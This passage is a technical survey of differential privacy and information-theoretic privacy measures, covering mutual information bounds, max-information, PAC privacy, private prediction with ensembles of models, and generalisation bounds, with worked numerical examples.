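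For some priors, the mutual information is within a factor of about two of this bound. Suppose each of 1,000 records is a 64-bit number, and the adversary knows that all the records are the same but considers all 2⁶⁴ values equally likely. The curator publishes a noisy count for every possible value. Replacing one record changes two counts by 1 each, so ε = 0.1 requires Laplace noise of scale 20. The true value's noisy count is about 1,000, while the highest of the others is typically around 880. An adversary who picks the value with the highest count is wrong less than 1% of the time, so the output provides about 44 nats of information about the dataset, compared with the bound of 100.

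Independent records give a much smaller total. The chain rule splits the information into n terms:

I(X;Y) = Σ I(Xᵢ;Y | X₁,…,Xᵢ₋₁) ≤ Σ I(Xᵢ;Y | X₋ᵢ) ≤ ½ε²n.

The first inequality holds because conditioning on independent records cannot decrease the information. The second inequality uses Bun and Steinke's result that the divergence between neighbours is at most ½ε² under ε-DP.

The sharper record-level limit, about ε²/8 for small ε, lowers the limit on the total for 1,000 records at ε = 0.1 from 5 nats to 1.25. Randomised response on 1,000 independent fair bits conveys almost exactly that much, so the limit cannot be improved further. The first inequality fails for the identical 64-bit numbers, where I(X₁;Y) is already 44 nats but I(X₁;Y | X₋₁) is zero.

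### Concentrated differential privacy

The same two arguments work for zCDP. Group privacy multiplies ρ by k² for a group of k, so the Rényi divergence of order α is at most αρn² for any two datasets of n records. Letting α fall to 1 bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence by ρn², and convexity then gives I(X;Y) ≤ ρn² for every prior. If the records are independent, each term in the chain rule is at most ρ, so I(X;Y) ≤ ρn.

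Bun and Steinke also prove a bound for records that are dependent within groups but independent between them. For groups of size ℓ, the bound is ρnℓ. For 250 families of four, in which relatives' records may be correlated in any way, the bound is 20 nats at ρ = 0.005.

The table's general bound for zCDP is 50 times the one for pure DP, partly because zCDP allows mechanisms to reveal more about the dataset. Bun and Steinke consider records with d yes-or-no attributes, where every record is a copy of the same random string. The curator publishes the share of people with each attribute, adding Gaussian noise of variance d/(2ρn²) to each share. With 1,000 people, 1,000 attributes and ρ = 0.005, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Each true share is 0 or 1, so an adversary can read about 94% of the attributes correctly. The output reveals more than 470 nats about the dataset, over four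 times what any 0.1-DP mechanism could. As the number of attributes grows, the total approaches ρn²/4, or 1,250 nats.

These bounds also limit how accurate a release can be. If an accurate answer would reveal more than the bound allows under some prior, the mechanism cannot be accurate. Suppose every record is the same one-megabyte file, and the adversary considers all possible one-megabyte files equally likely. Publishing an accurate count of each possible file would identify the file in the dataset and convey about 5.5 million nats. Under pure DP with ε = 0.1, the bound nε rules this out for datasets of fewer than about 55 million records. Under zCDP with ρ = 0.005, the bound ρn² rules it out for fewer than about 33,000.

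Approximate DP has no such requirement. Bun and Steinke cite algorithms that need only on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε records, a few hundred at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, however many possible values there are. One approach adds noise only to the counts of values that occur in the data, then publishes the values whose noisy counts exceed a threshold. The noisy count of a value that only one person holds almost never exceeds the threshold, and δ accounts for the rare cases when it does. A few hundred identical files can therefore yield millions of nats of mutual information under a strict (ε,δ) guarantee.

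### De's construction

That example relies on enormous records, but De shows that approximate DP fails to limit the total even when each record is a single bit. De credits the construction to a conversation with Salil Vadhan. The dataset has n bits, and flipping one bit produces a neighbour.

The construction starts with a collection of about 2^((1−η)n) datasets, where η is a small constant, such that any two differ in at least η²n/8 bits. Choosing datasets at random can produce such a collection. The adversary's prior gives each of these datasets the same probability and all others zero.

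The second ingredient is a set of 80n queries that distinguish these datasets. Around each dataset in the collection, De places a function shaped like a tent. It peaks at that dataset, drops by 1 with each bit that changes, and reaches zero before the next tent begins. Each query is the sum of these tents, each with a random sign. Changing one record changes the answer to any query by at most 1. But for any two datasets in the collection, at least a tenth of the answers differ by an amount proportional to n.

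The curator then adds Gaussian noise to the answers. The variance needed for (ε,δ)-DP grows only in proportion to log(1/δ), so even with an exponentially small δ = 2^(−Cn), the noise is smaller than the gaps between the sets of answers if the constant C is small enough. With probability at least 1 − 2^(−n), the noisy answers are closest to those of the true dataset, so the adversary recovers all the bits. The mutual information is at least (1 − 2η)n bits. For large enough n, this works for any fixed ε and η between 0 and 1, though C depends on both.

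The constants make this result relevant only for very large n. With ε = η = 0.1, the proof requires a C of about 10⁻¹³, so δ falls to 10⁻⁹ only when n is in the hundreds of trillions. The result is also consistent with the zCDP bound. De's mechanism satisfies ρ-zCDP because it adds Gaussian noise, but its ρ makes ρn² far larger than the entropy of n bits.

*Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes a related mechanism that works at realistic sizes. It uses an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings (codewords) that all differ from one another in many bits. The mechanism finds the codeword nearest to the dataset and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the number of bits in which the two differ. If the result is below a threshold, it publishes the codeword. Otherwise it publishes a blank.

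If two neighbouring datasets have the same nearest codeword, the output depends only on the noisy distance, which is ε-DP. If their nearest codewords differ, both datasets are far from the code, and the mechanism publishes a codeword with probability at most δ. The mechanism is therefore (ε,δ)-DP.

For a million people, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, it is enough for codewords to differ in at least 1,659 places. The theorem that Rogers and colleagues use guarantees a code with at least 2^900,000 such codewords. Suppose the adversary knows that the dataset is one of these codewords and considers them all equally likely. The mechanism then publishes the exact dataset with probability at least 1 − 10⁻⁹ and conveys about 620,000 nats, whereas a 0.1-DP mechanism can convey at most 100,000.

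Group privacy explains the difference. Under pure DP, it still gives a finite bound when all n records change. Under approximate DP, the δ term grows with the size of the group, and the guarantee becomes vacuous for groups of about ln(1/δ)/ε people, or roughly 200 in this example. Two codewords differ in many more records than that, so group privacy doesn't limit how well an adversary can tell them apart.

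Neither De's prior nor the prior on the code is a product prior. Someone who knows all the bits but one can work out the last, so the conditional information about each record is zero. If the million bits are instead independent and fair, the dataset is almost never close to a codeword, so the mechanism publishes a blank with probability above 1 − 2δ. Its output then carries only about 0.001 nats of information.

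### Independent choices about who is included

Under approximate DP, independence alone does not bound the mutual information, because even one record can convey unlimited information if both it and the output have infinitely many possible values. One way to restore a bound is to make membership the only secret. The adversary already knows the contents of m examples, and a separate fair coin Sᵢ determines whether the i-th is included in the dataset. The secret is then m independent bits, however large the examples are. Under the add/remove definition of neighbours, changing one Sᵢ produces a neighbouring dataset.

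For this setting, Steinke and Zakynthinou proved in 2020 that

I(S;Y) ≤ (e^ε − 1 + δ)·m.

With 1,000 examples, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, that is 105 nats. The coins contain only 693 nats in total, so the bound becomes uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.53. Steinke and colleagues sharpen it to

I(S;Y) ≤ ⅛ε²m + δm·ln 2,

which is 1.26 nats in the same example.

Their proof starts with the chain rule, which reduces the problem to one coin with all the others known. It then uses a fact about any (ε,δ)-DP mechanism whose input is a single bit. Someone can reproduce its output exactly by processing the answer of a simpler mechanism, which reveals the bit with certainty with probability δ and otherwise runs randomised response. By the data-processing inequality, the original mechanism conveys no more than the simpler one:

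δ·ln 2 + (1 − δ)·(ln 2 − h(e^ε/(1 + e^ε))) nats per coin.

The term in the second pair of brackets is at most ε²/8, which gives the bound. Before this last simplification the result is exact, since a curator could achieve it by applying the simpler mechanism to each coin separately.

Steinke and colleagues also cover the case where a biased coin decides whether each example is included. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the limit is 0.111 nats per example for a fair coin, but it falls to 0.0046 nats if each example has only a 1% chance of inclusion. An adversary who is already 99% sure that an example is absent has little left to learn on average.

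If the contents of the records are secret, the total depends on how many values a record can have. For independent records, adding up the record-level bounds gives a bound on the total. The improved version of Asoodeh and colleagues' bound gives 345 nats for 1,000 records that each take one of 1,000 equally likely values, at ε = 0.1 and a small δ, while under pure DP the total is at most 5 nats.

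### Max-information

A stricter measure than mutual information comes from replacing the average with a maximum. Mutual information is the average of ln(Pr[X = x | Y = y]/Pr[X = x]) over the datasets and outputs that actually occur together. Max-information, which Cynthia Dwork, Vitaly Feldman and others introduced in 2015 to study overfitting, is the largest value that this logarithm can take. It is therefore the pointwise maximal leakage of the worst output. (Rogers and colleagues use powers of 2 and measure it in bits. The values here are in nats unless the text says otherwise.)

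Under ε-DP, max-information is at most nε for every prior. The probability of an output given one dataset is at most e^(nε) times its probability given any other, and therefore at most e^(nε) times its overall probability. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a dataset is at most e^(nε) times its prior probability.

An approximate version allows for rare exceptions. Let Y′ be the output of a separate run on an independently drawn dataset, so that it carries no information about X. The β-approximate max-information is at most k if

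Pr[(X,Y) ∈ O] ≤ e^k·Pr[(X,Y′) ∈ O] + β

for every set O of dataset–output pairs. Anything that would be unlikely if the output had nothing to do with the data therefore remains fairly unlikely when the output does depend on it.

For independent records from a common distribution, Rogers and colleagues quote a much smaller limit for pure DP:

½ε²n + ε·√(½n·ln(2/β)).

With 1,000 records, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01, this is 10.1 nats instead of 100. The first term is the 5 nats from the bound on mutual information. The second allows for variation around the average. This variation grows only with √n because the records' contributions partly cancel.

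Bounding max-information through mutual information instead gives a much weaker result. Rogers and colleagues prove that if the mutual information is m bits, the β-approximate max-information is at most (m + 0.54)/β bits. For 5 nats of mutual information and β = 0.01, this bound is 537 nats. It is so large because mutual information is an average, which only weakly limits how large the exceptions can be.

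The main theorem of Rogers and colleagues extends the result to (ε,δ)-DP, again for independent records from a common distribution. For ε up to ½, the approximate max-information is of order

ε²n + n√(δ/ε),

with β equal to e^(−ε²n) plus a term of order n√(δ/ε). The proof adds up one logarithm of posterior to prior for each record, as in the chain rule. Under pure DP each of these is bounded. Under approximate DP a few can be very large, so the proof sets aside the rare cases in which this happens and counts them in β. The constants are large. The leading term in the proof is roughly 80ε²n, compared with ½ε²n for pure DP, so for fair bits the theorem is informative only when ε is below about 0.1.

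The theorem also gives a bound on mutual information when the records are independent and each takes one of |𝒳| possible values. This bound depends on ln|𝒳|, whereas an earlier bound by McGregor and colleagues grew roughly with |𝒳|². However, the new bound includes a term of order n²√(δ/ε)·ln|𝒳|, so it requires a very small δ. For n = 1,000 records, |𝒳| = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, δ must be about 2 × 10⁻¹³ for this term to be as small as nε², ignoring constants.

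No version of the theorem can cover every prior, because the codeword mechanism has very large max-information when the dataset is known to be a codeword. The same problem can arise when the records start out independent. Suppose a million people hold independent fair bits, and a curator publishes about 99,000 parity checks, each revealing whether a particular group of bits contains an odd number of 1s. These checks narrow the dataset to a shifted copy of the code. The curator then runs the codeword mechanism on that copy, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁹, and almost certainly publishes all one million bits.

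The parity checks contain only a tenth of the information in the dataset, and the second release would have revealed almost nothing if the adversary had still considered the bits independent. But the parity checks leave the adversary with a posterior that is not a product distribution, and this posterior is the prior for the second release. A pure DP mechanism could safely come second, because its limit of nε holds for every prior. The theorem for approximate DP requires independent records, so to use it the curator has to make the approximately private release first.

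## From mutual information back to the adversary's guess

A limit of 5 or 100 nats is hard to judge without knowing how often an adversary with that much information would guess right. In *PAC Privacy*, Xiao and Devadas (2023) prove an inequality that turns mutual information into a limit on the success rate of any attack. They use it to build a new guarantee, PAC privacy, which limits the posterior success rate for a stated distribution of the data.

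### The success-rate inequality

An attack is any rule that turns the output into a guess, together with a test of whether the guess is good enough. The test might require Alice's exact record, her income to within $1,000, or the right answer to whether she is in the data. Let p be the prior success rate, which is the highest probability of passing the test without seeing the output. Let s be the attack's success rate with the output, and write

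d(s‖p) = s·ln(s/p) + (1 − s)·ln((1 − s)/(1 − p))

for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability s and one that does so with probability p. For every attack that does at least as well as the best prior guess,

d(s‖p) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof compares the real attack with a sham one. In the sham attack, the curator draws a second dataset from the prior, runs the mechanism on it and gives the adversary the output Y′. The adversary applies the same rule, but the guess still has to match the original dataset X. Since Y′ is independent of X, the sham attack succeeds with probability r ≤ p.

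The divergence between the joint distributions of (X,Y) and (X,Y′) equals I(X;Y). Whether the attack succeeds depends only on the pair and the adversary's own randomness, and processing cannot increase a divergence, so d(s‖r) ≤ I(X;Y). Raising the second coin's probability from r to p brings it closer to s, so d(s‖p) ≤ d(s‖r).

If the adversary also knows some Z, the same argument works with I(X;Y | Z) and the best success rate given Z. When Z is all the other records, this limits the informed adversary's success rate in terms of record-level mutual information.

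Pinsker's inequality gives a simpler but weaker limit:

s ≤ p + √(½·I(X;Y)).

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, is a special case. If X has N equally likely values and only an exact guess counts, then p = 1/N and the success-rate inequality becomes

I(X;Y) ≥ ln N − h(s) − (1 − s)·ln(N − 1).

A common simplification is s ≤ (I(X;Y) + ln 2)/ln N.

| Prior success rate | Information in nats | Highest posterior success rate | Pinsker limit |
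|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01 | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 83.8% | 85.4% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| 1% | 1 | 36% | 71.7% |

The Pinsker form is nearly exact when the prior is 1/2 and the information is small, but it is loose for small priors. Both forms no longer limit the adversary's success once the information is large enough. The sharper form allows certainty at ln(1/p) nats, where p is the prior. This is 0.693 nats for a prior of 1/2 and 4.6 nats for a prior of 1%.

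The sharper limit is the best possible for N equally likely values, because a mechanism that reports the true value with probability s, and otherwise reports one of the others uniformly at random, conveys exactly d(s‖1/N) nats.

The limit for guessing one record can be much lower if the information is spread over many records. Xiao and Devadas consider independent records with 100 equally likely values each, and a mechanism that ignores the order of the records. If the output carries 1 nat about the whole dataset, the general limit for guessing one record is 36%. They reduce it to 17% for 10 records and 6% for 50. By the chain rule, the information about the separate records adds up to at most 1 nat, and by symmetry each record has an equal share, which lowers the limits further, to about 8% and 3.6%.

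### The cost of converting twice

A curator with a differential privacy guarantee could bound the mutual information first and then apply the success-rate inequality. How much weaker the resulting limit is depends on the information bound. For an informed adversary with an even prior on a single bit, ε = 1 directly limits the success rate to 73.1%. Going through mutual information instead gives the following limits.

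| Information bound at ε = 1 | Nats | Limit on an even guess |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence between neighbours | 0.462 | 94% |
| The same bound averaged over a fair bit | 0.231 | 82.6% |
| Sharpest limit for any record and prior | 0.123 | 74.3% |
| Exact maximum for a fair bit | 0.111 | 73.1% |

The exact maximum of the mutual information gives a tight bound on the adversary's success rate, because randomised response reaches that maximum and meets the success-rate inequality with equality. The weaker information bounds also allow mechanisms that are not ε-DP.

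When the record has more possible values, even a sharp bound on mutual information can give a much looser limit on the adversary's guess than the direct one. If the record has 100 equally likely values, the direct limit on the probability of an exact guess is 2.7%, but the 0.123-nat bound allows 9.1%. The mechanism that conveys the most information makes a large group of values somewhat more likely, which helps little with a single guess. The mechanism that helps most with a single guess, 100-valued randomised response, conveys only 0.0097 nats.

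A bound on the mutual information between the whole dataset and the output may not limit an adversary's guess about one person. For 1,000 independent fair bits at ε = 0.1, the bound is about 1.25 nats. That is more than the ln 2 nats in one fair bit, so it doesn't limit how well the adversary can guess one person's bit, although the direct bound limits the chance of a correct guess to 52.5%. If the mechanism treats everyone alike, dividing the bound by 1,000 gives 52.5% again. Otherwise, the bound doesn't rule out the output revealing one person's entire bit.

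### Min-entropy leakage

Smith (2009) argues in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that mutual information is a poor guide to whether an adversary can guess a secret in one try. For example, suppose one mechanism publishes the first 8 bits of a random 64-bit key, and another publishes the whole key with probability ⅛ and a blank otherwise. Both convey 8 bits of information, or 5.5 nats, but the adversary's chance of guessing the key is 2⁻⁵⁶ with the first mechanism and about 12.5% with the second. The success-rate inequality gives an upper bound of 13.4% for both, which is close to the actual chance for the second mechanism but far above it for the first.

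Min-entropy leakage tracks the guess directly. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the posterior and prior success rates when only an exact guess counts. The posterior success rate, for an adversary who always chooses the most likely value, is

Σ_y max_x Pr[X = x]·Pr[Y = y | X = x].

In the example, the leakage is 5.5 nats for the first mechanism and 42 for the second.

Differential privacy limits this quantity. We fix all the records but one and choose a reference value x* for the remaining record. Under ε-DP, Pr[Y = y | X = x] is at most e^ε times Pr[Y = y | X = x*], so the sum is at most e^ε times the prior success rate. The leakage about one record is therefore at most ε. Alvim and colleagues obtain 2ε because they use add/remove neighbours.

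Low min-entropy leakage does not imply differential privacy, and neither does low mutual information. In their example of a mechanism that only rules out one of 1,000 values, the min-entropy leakage is at most 0.001 nats under any prior, yet the mechanism is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε. They still suggest the maximum leakage over priors as a plausible definition of privacy, because in some settings the probability of a correct guess is what matters.

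A measure based on the adversary's best guess also misses changes in belief that don't change the guess. If 1% of people have a disease and a person reports their status by randomised response with ε = 1, a positive answer raises the adversary's belief that they have it from 1% to 2.7%. The best guess is "healthy" whichever answer the person gives, and it is still right 99% of the time, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. The mutual information is 0.0046 nats.

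### Calibrating noise by simulation

A mechanism satisfies PAC privacy, named after "probably approximately correct" learning, for a stated data distribution and attack if no adversary can reach a specified success rate, even with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the distribution and the mechanism. In practice, the curator adds enough noise to limit I(X;Y) to b nats, and the success-rate inequality then bounds the success rate of every attack.

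For a single number f(X) with variance v, Gaussian noise of variance σ² keeps the information below

½·ln(1 + v/σ²) ≤ v/(2σ²),

so a noise variance of v/(2b) is enough. Differential privacy would base the noise on the sensitivity of f. Here it depends on how much f varies across datasets drawn from the stated distribution, which the curator can estimate by simulation.

For outputs with many coordinates, Xiao and Devadas use the following procedure.

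1. Draw many datasets from the distribution and run the algorithm on each.
2. Estimate the covariance of the outputs, and find its principal directions and their variances λ₁, …, λ_d.
3. Add Gaussian noise with variance √λᵢ·(√λ₁ + … + √λ_d)/(2b) along the i-th direction.

Directions in which the output never varies need no noise, so a model with thousands of parameters may not need noise in all of them. The curator can also treat the algorithm as a black box. Estimates from a finite number of runs can be wrong, so the procedure adds a safety margin and guarantees the budget only with a chosen level of confidence. It also requires a known bound on the size of the outputs. If the algorithm is itself random, a second procedure runs it on pairs of datasets with the same random seeds and sets the noise according to the average squared distance between the outputs.

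In one experiment, Xiao and Devadas included each of the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, with probability ½ and published the average image. For a budget of 1 nat, they needed noise with an average length of 0.28, compared with 17.7 under a worst-case analysis. In another, they trained a small neural network on half of the 70,000 handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Adding enough noise to meet the same budget reduced the network's accuracy from 94.8% to 93.5%.

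However, 1 nat is more than ln 2, so the success-rate inequality does not limit membership inference against a particular image in either experiment. Because images are included independently, the chain rule limits the average success rate over all images to about 50.3%, but an unusual image could be far more exposed. The worst-case noise, which is 63 times larger, would limit the success rate to about 50.1% for every image.

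The calibration can also add more noise than its budget requires. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) show in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* that the covariance bound equals the true information only when the noisy output is Gaussian. For a fair bit published with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, the bound is 1.63 nats, although the bit contains only 0.693 nats. They propose optimising the noise against a simulated adversary who tries to recover the data, so that the information actually revealed matches the budget.

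### Composition when the adversary chooses the queries

If the curator fixes the queries in advance and uses independent noise for each, the information budgets add up by the chain rule. The argument given earlier for repeated releases shows this, although Xiao and Devadas write that mutual information need not add up in this case. Calibrating the releases together can require less noise. For two sets of averages from a sample of hospital patients, joint calibration reduced the average length of the noise from 7.32 to 4.57 at the same total budget.

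This accounting can fail when an adversary chooses each query after seeing earlier answers. Suppose the secret is which of 128 possible datasets the curator holds, and a query returns 1 for one of them and 0 for the rest. Under the original prior, the variance of the answer is about 0.008. If earlier answers have narrowed the possibilities to that dataset and one other, the variance is 0.25. Noise calibrated to the original prior would then have about 1/32 of the variance it needs.

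Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, solve this problem by having the curator track what the adversary knows. After every answer, the curator updates the probabilities of the possible datasets by Bayes' rule, just as an ideal adversary would. The next answer gets noise based on its variance under this posterior. Given any history, answer t therefore reveals at most b_t nats on average, and the chain rule gives

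I(X;Y₁,…,Y_T) ≤ b₁ + … + b_T,

even if the adversary chooses the queries maliciously. Zhu and colleagues report that an earlier result for adaptive queries on a fixed secret dataset forced a choice between a total that grew with T² and noise large enough for a worst-case guarantee.

The curator must be able to keep track of every possible dataset. Zhu and colleagues' experiments use 128 subsets of a pool of records, with each record in exactly 64 of them. The curator trains a model on each subset and picks one subset at random as the secret. Anyone who knows the pool starts with a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether a given record is in the secret subset.

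### A million private predictions

The curator keeps all 128 models and answers each query with a noisy prediction. Every model votes for a label. The curator adds noise to the secret model's vote, according to how much the votes vary under the current posterior, and releases the label with the highest score.

For the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues set a budget of 2⁻³² nats per query. A million queries then total 0.00023 nats, which limits an adversary's success rate at guessing membership to 51.08% for every image in the pool. The predictions were 87.79% accurate on test images. Without noise, a model trained on one subset was 95.80% accurate, and a model trained on the full pool was 97.37% accurate.

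Accuracy was 87.90% with a budget of 2⁻¹⁶ nats per query and hardly changed with stricter budgets, down to 2⁻³². When all 128 models agree, the answer reveals nothing about which subset is secret, so it needs no noise. When they disagree, a tiny budget requires so much noise that the answer is almost a random choice among the labels that received votes. Accuracy fell more on tasks where the models agreed less. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 84.02% for a model trained on all the data to 56.11%, and on film reviews it fell from 87.10% to 69.10%.

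Zhu and colleagues also attacked their own system, using the best possible rule for inferring membership from the answers. After a million queries at 2⁻³² nats each, the attack was right 49.85% of the time, no better than chance. At 2⁻²⁴ nats per query, it was right 50.47% of the time, compared with a limit of 67.09%. The attacker queried training images in random order, but a better choice of queries might reveal more.

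The curator can answer an unlimited number of queries by training a new model on private predictions for public images and releasing it. Zhu and colleagues labelled 210,000 images and kept the 40% with reliable labels. The resulting model was 91.86% accurate on CIFAR-10, and an adversary guessing membership would be right at most 50.49% of the time. For comparison, they cite 94.7% accuracy for differentially private training at ε = 1 that starts from a model trained on public images.

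### The comparison with (0.04, 10⁻⁵)-DP

In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues describe the 51.08% limit as "the same guarantee as" (0.04, 10⁻⁵)-DP. The formula for the success rate under approximate DP does give about 51% at these parameters, but the match holds only for the success rate of a guess between two equally likely options. Zhu and colleagues say in the paper that the two notions differ semantically and that they report the DP parameters as a familiar reference.

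The matching ε depends on the prior. With the same budget of 0.00023 nats, an attack with a prior success rate of 1 in 128 can reach 0.98%, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.23 for a single record. *PAC Privacy and Black-Box Privatization* (Xiao and Devadas, 2025) uses a six-digit phone passcode as an example of a secret. If all million codes are equally likely, the success rate can rise from one in a million to 71 in a million under the same budget, which corresponds to an ε of about 4. A randomised response over the million codes reaches this limit.

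The success rate is also an average over outputs, so the budget permits rare but complete disclosures, just as it permits the mechanism that publishes one random record. A mechanism could publish the entire secret subset with probability 4.8 × 10⁻⁵, or about one run in 21,000, and a blank otherwise. This would convey 0.00023 nats, which equals the budget for a million queries, but the probability of complete disclosure would be nearly five times what δ = 10⁻⁵ allows.

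The two guarantees may also protect different secrets. Someone who hands their data to a curator probably wants to hide that they are in the pool. Zhu and colleagues' adversary already knows the pool and wants to learn which half of it the curator used. Suppose all 128 models answer "no" to some query if Alice is not in the pool. If she is, the 64 models trained on her record have memorised it and answer "yes". With a tiny budget, the released answer is "yes" about half the time. Without her, the models agree, so the curator adds no noise and the answer is always "no". A single "yes" therefore proves that she is in the pool, even though it reveals almost nothing about whether she is in the secret subset. The mechanism would need a δ of about ½ to satisfy differential privacy for membership in the pool.

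This also helps explain why accuracy holds up with such small budgets. The unanimous answers depend on the pool, which the guarantee assumes is known. A differentially private algorithm, by contrast, has to hide every record in its input, so its accuracy must fall to chance as its ε and δ go to zero. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, differentially private predictions approached random guessing as the number of queries grew.

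### Text generation and databases

In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) extend private prediction to language models. They trained 128 versions of the language model GPT-2-small on overlapping subsets of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each token (a word or part of a word), the versions vote among candidates that a public model suggests. All versions sample with the same public random numbers, so those with similar predictions usually choose the same token, and the vote needs less noise.

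With a budget of 2⁻³² nats per token, the system kept 74% of the improvement from training on the private text. The adversary's chance of guessing membership correctly after a million tokens is again at most 51.08%. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani estimate from the entropy of the posterior that the tokens revealed only about 17% of the budgeted information.

They also planted a distinctive text, known as a canary, and made the models memorise it. Membership inference on the canary did no better than chance, but the system still produced the text, at about the same rate whether or not the secret version had memorised it. As with Alice's record, the problem is that versions trained on the canary can put it in the output even if the secret version has never seen it.

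Battiston, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SIMD-PAC-DB*, apply PAC privacy to database queries. An earlier system ran each query on 128 subsets of the data. Theirs computes the results for 64 subsets in one pass, using roughly twice the resources of an ordinary query. They correctly state that a budget of ¼ nat limits an adversary's success at guessing membership to about 84%. They also state that 1/128 nat limits it to 53%, but the inequality gives 56.2%.

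Their system can draw new subsets for every query and count the budget per query instead of per session. The limit then applies to membership in the subset used for one query. Zhu and colleagues avoid redrawing because the probability that a given record appears in at least one subset quickly approaches 1. After ten independent draws it is 99.9%, so an adversary can be almost certain that the curator used the record at some point without seeing any answers.

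### Objections and replies

The most common objection to PAC privacy is that it requires a known data distribution. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* warns more generally about definitions that replace the worst-case dataset with one drawn from a distribution. If the real data or the adversary's beliefs don't fit the assumed distribution, a limit calculated under it may not hold. These definitions are still tempting because statisticians often make distributional assumptions anyway, and because an adversary who knows all but one bit of the data seems unrealistic.

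Xiao and Devadas accept that their method does not work if the curator cannot simulate the data, whereas a proven differential privacy guarantee holds regardless of the prior. They respond that the curator can create the necessary uncertainty by using a random subset of the records. The curator's procedure then determines the probability of inclusion, so it does not have to be assumed from the population. This makes the prior reliable for inferences about the subset, but not about the pool it was drawn from.

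They also argue that an adversary who knows the pool and the sampling method is the strongest one to consider, since any inference that is hard for this adversary is harder for someone who knows less. That is true when both adversaries want to learn which records the curator used. The argument does not apply to an adversary who wants to learn what the pool contains, because the informed adversary already knows this.

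Zhu and colleagues concede that differential privacy gives a stronger guarantee than PAC privacy's average-case one, since it does not depend on the input distribution. They defend PAC privacy on practical grounds. For a large neural network, nobody knows a tight bound on how much one record can change a prediction, so differentially private methods have to clip gradients or split the data among many models, which reduces accuracy. PAC privacy uses simulation instead of deriving such a bound, and it adds little noise when an algorithm's output is stable.

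They also point out that one information budget covers attacks on groups, while differential privacy needs a larger ε for each additional person. A group attack usually has a lower prior success rate, so the limit on its posterior success rate is also lower, but the limit on the ratio of posterior to prior is higher, as with the passcode.

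## What the two guarantees imply about generalisation

A model overfits if it does better on its training records than on new records from the same population. It can do so only if it depends on the particular records in its training set. Limiting what the model reveals about those records therefore also limits how much it can overfit.

### From information to the generalisation gap

Let ℓ(y, x) be the loss of model y on record x, for example 1 if the model misclassifies the record and 0 if not. Write L(y) for the expected loss on a new record. The generalisation gap is

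G = L(Y) − (1/n)·Σ ℓ(Y, Xᵢ),

the loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove that if the n records are independent draws from one distribution, then

|E[G]| ≤ √(2σ²·I(X;Y)/n).

Here σ describes how widely the loss on a random record varies. For every fixed model and every λ, the loss minus its mean must satisfy ln E[e^(λ(ℓ − L))] ≤ λ²σ²/2. Any loss between 0 and 1 satisfies this with σ = ½, which simplifies the bound to √(I(X;Y)/(2n)).

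The proof, like that of the success-rate inequality, compares (X,Y) with (X,Y′), where Y′ is a model trained on a separate, independent dataset. A standard formula due to Donsker and Varadhan bounds the divergence between the two, which is I(X;Y), from below for any λ:

I(X;Y) ≥ λ·E[G(X,Y)] − ln E[e^(λG(X,Y′))].

Since Y′ is independent of X, G(X,Y′) is an average of n independent terms with mean zero, so the last logarithm is at most λ²σ²/2n. Setting λ = n·E[G]/σ² gives I(X;Y) ≥ n·E[G]²/2σ², which is the theorem.

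Xu and Raginsky credit the approach to Daniel Russo and James Zou, who proved a similar bound for learners that choose from a finite set of models. Russo and Zou measure the mutual information between the chosen model and the training losses of all the candidates. This quantity is never more than I(X;Y).

With 1,000 independent records, 1 nat of information limits the expected generalisation gap to 2.2 percentage points of error. Under PAC privacy, a budget of 1 nat placed no limit on membership inference against a particular image. 1 nat still limits the gap because the gap is an average over all the records, and 1 nat cannot reveal much about most of them.

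### The bound for private learners

For independent records, ε-DP limits I(X;Y) to ½ε²n nats. Substituting this into the theorem gives an expected gap of at most ε/2 for any loss between 0 and 1. If a learner with ε = 0.1 misclassifies 3% of its training records on average, it will misclassify at most 8% of new ones on average.

The limit on an adversary's beliefs leads to a better bound without going through mutual information. Given the model, the expected loss on the i-th training record is an average over the posterior for that record, while the expected loss on a new record is the same average over the prior. Since the loss is between 0 and 1, the two can differ by no more than the largest possible change in a belief, which is

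(e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1).

This is about ε/4 for small ε and never exceeds 1, whereas ε/2 says nothing once ε reaches 2.

These implications for generalisation depend on the records being independent. Suppose an analyst takes the noisy mean for the 1,000 households that share a water supply, and predicts contamination everywhere if it is above ½ and nowhere otherwise. At ε = 0.1 the prediction is almost certainly right for every household in the data. It is wrong half the time for a household with a different supply, so the gap in accuracy is 50 percentage points instead of 5.

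The loss must also be bounded, or at least have the light tails that σ describes. If the loss ranges from 0 to B, the bounds scale by a factor of B. Approximate DP cannot replace pure DP in this derivation, because an (ε,δ)-DP mechanism can convey unlimited information about large records.

The theorem limits only the average gap over many training runs. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, bound the probability of a gap larger than α in either direction by

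(b + 1)/(2nα² − 1),

where b is the mutual information in bits. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.1, b is at most 7.2, so the probability of a gap above 10 percentage points is at most 43%. Max-information gives about 1% for the same learner, because it limits how much more likely any rare event can become. Information alone cannot do nearly as well. Bassily and colleagues construct a learner that reveals only a constant number of bits, yet has a gap of at least ½ with probability at least 1/n.

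### Hiding which of two records was used

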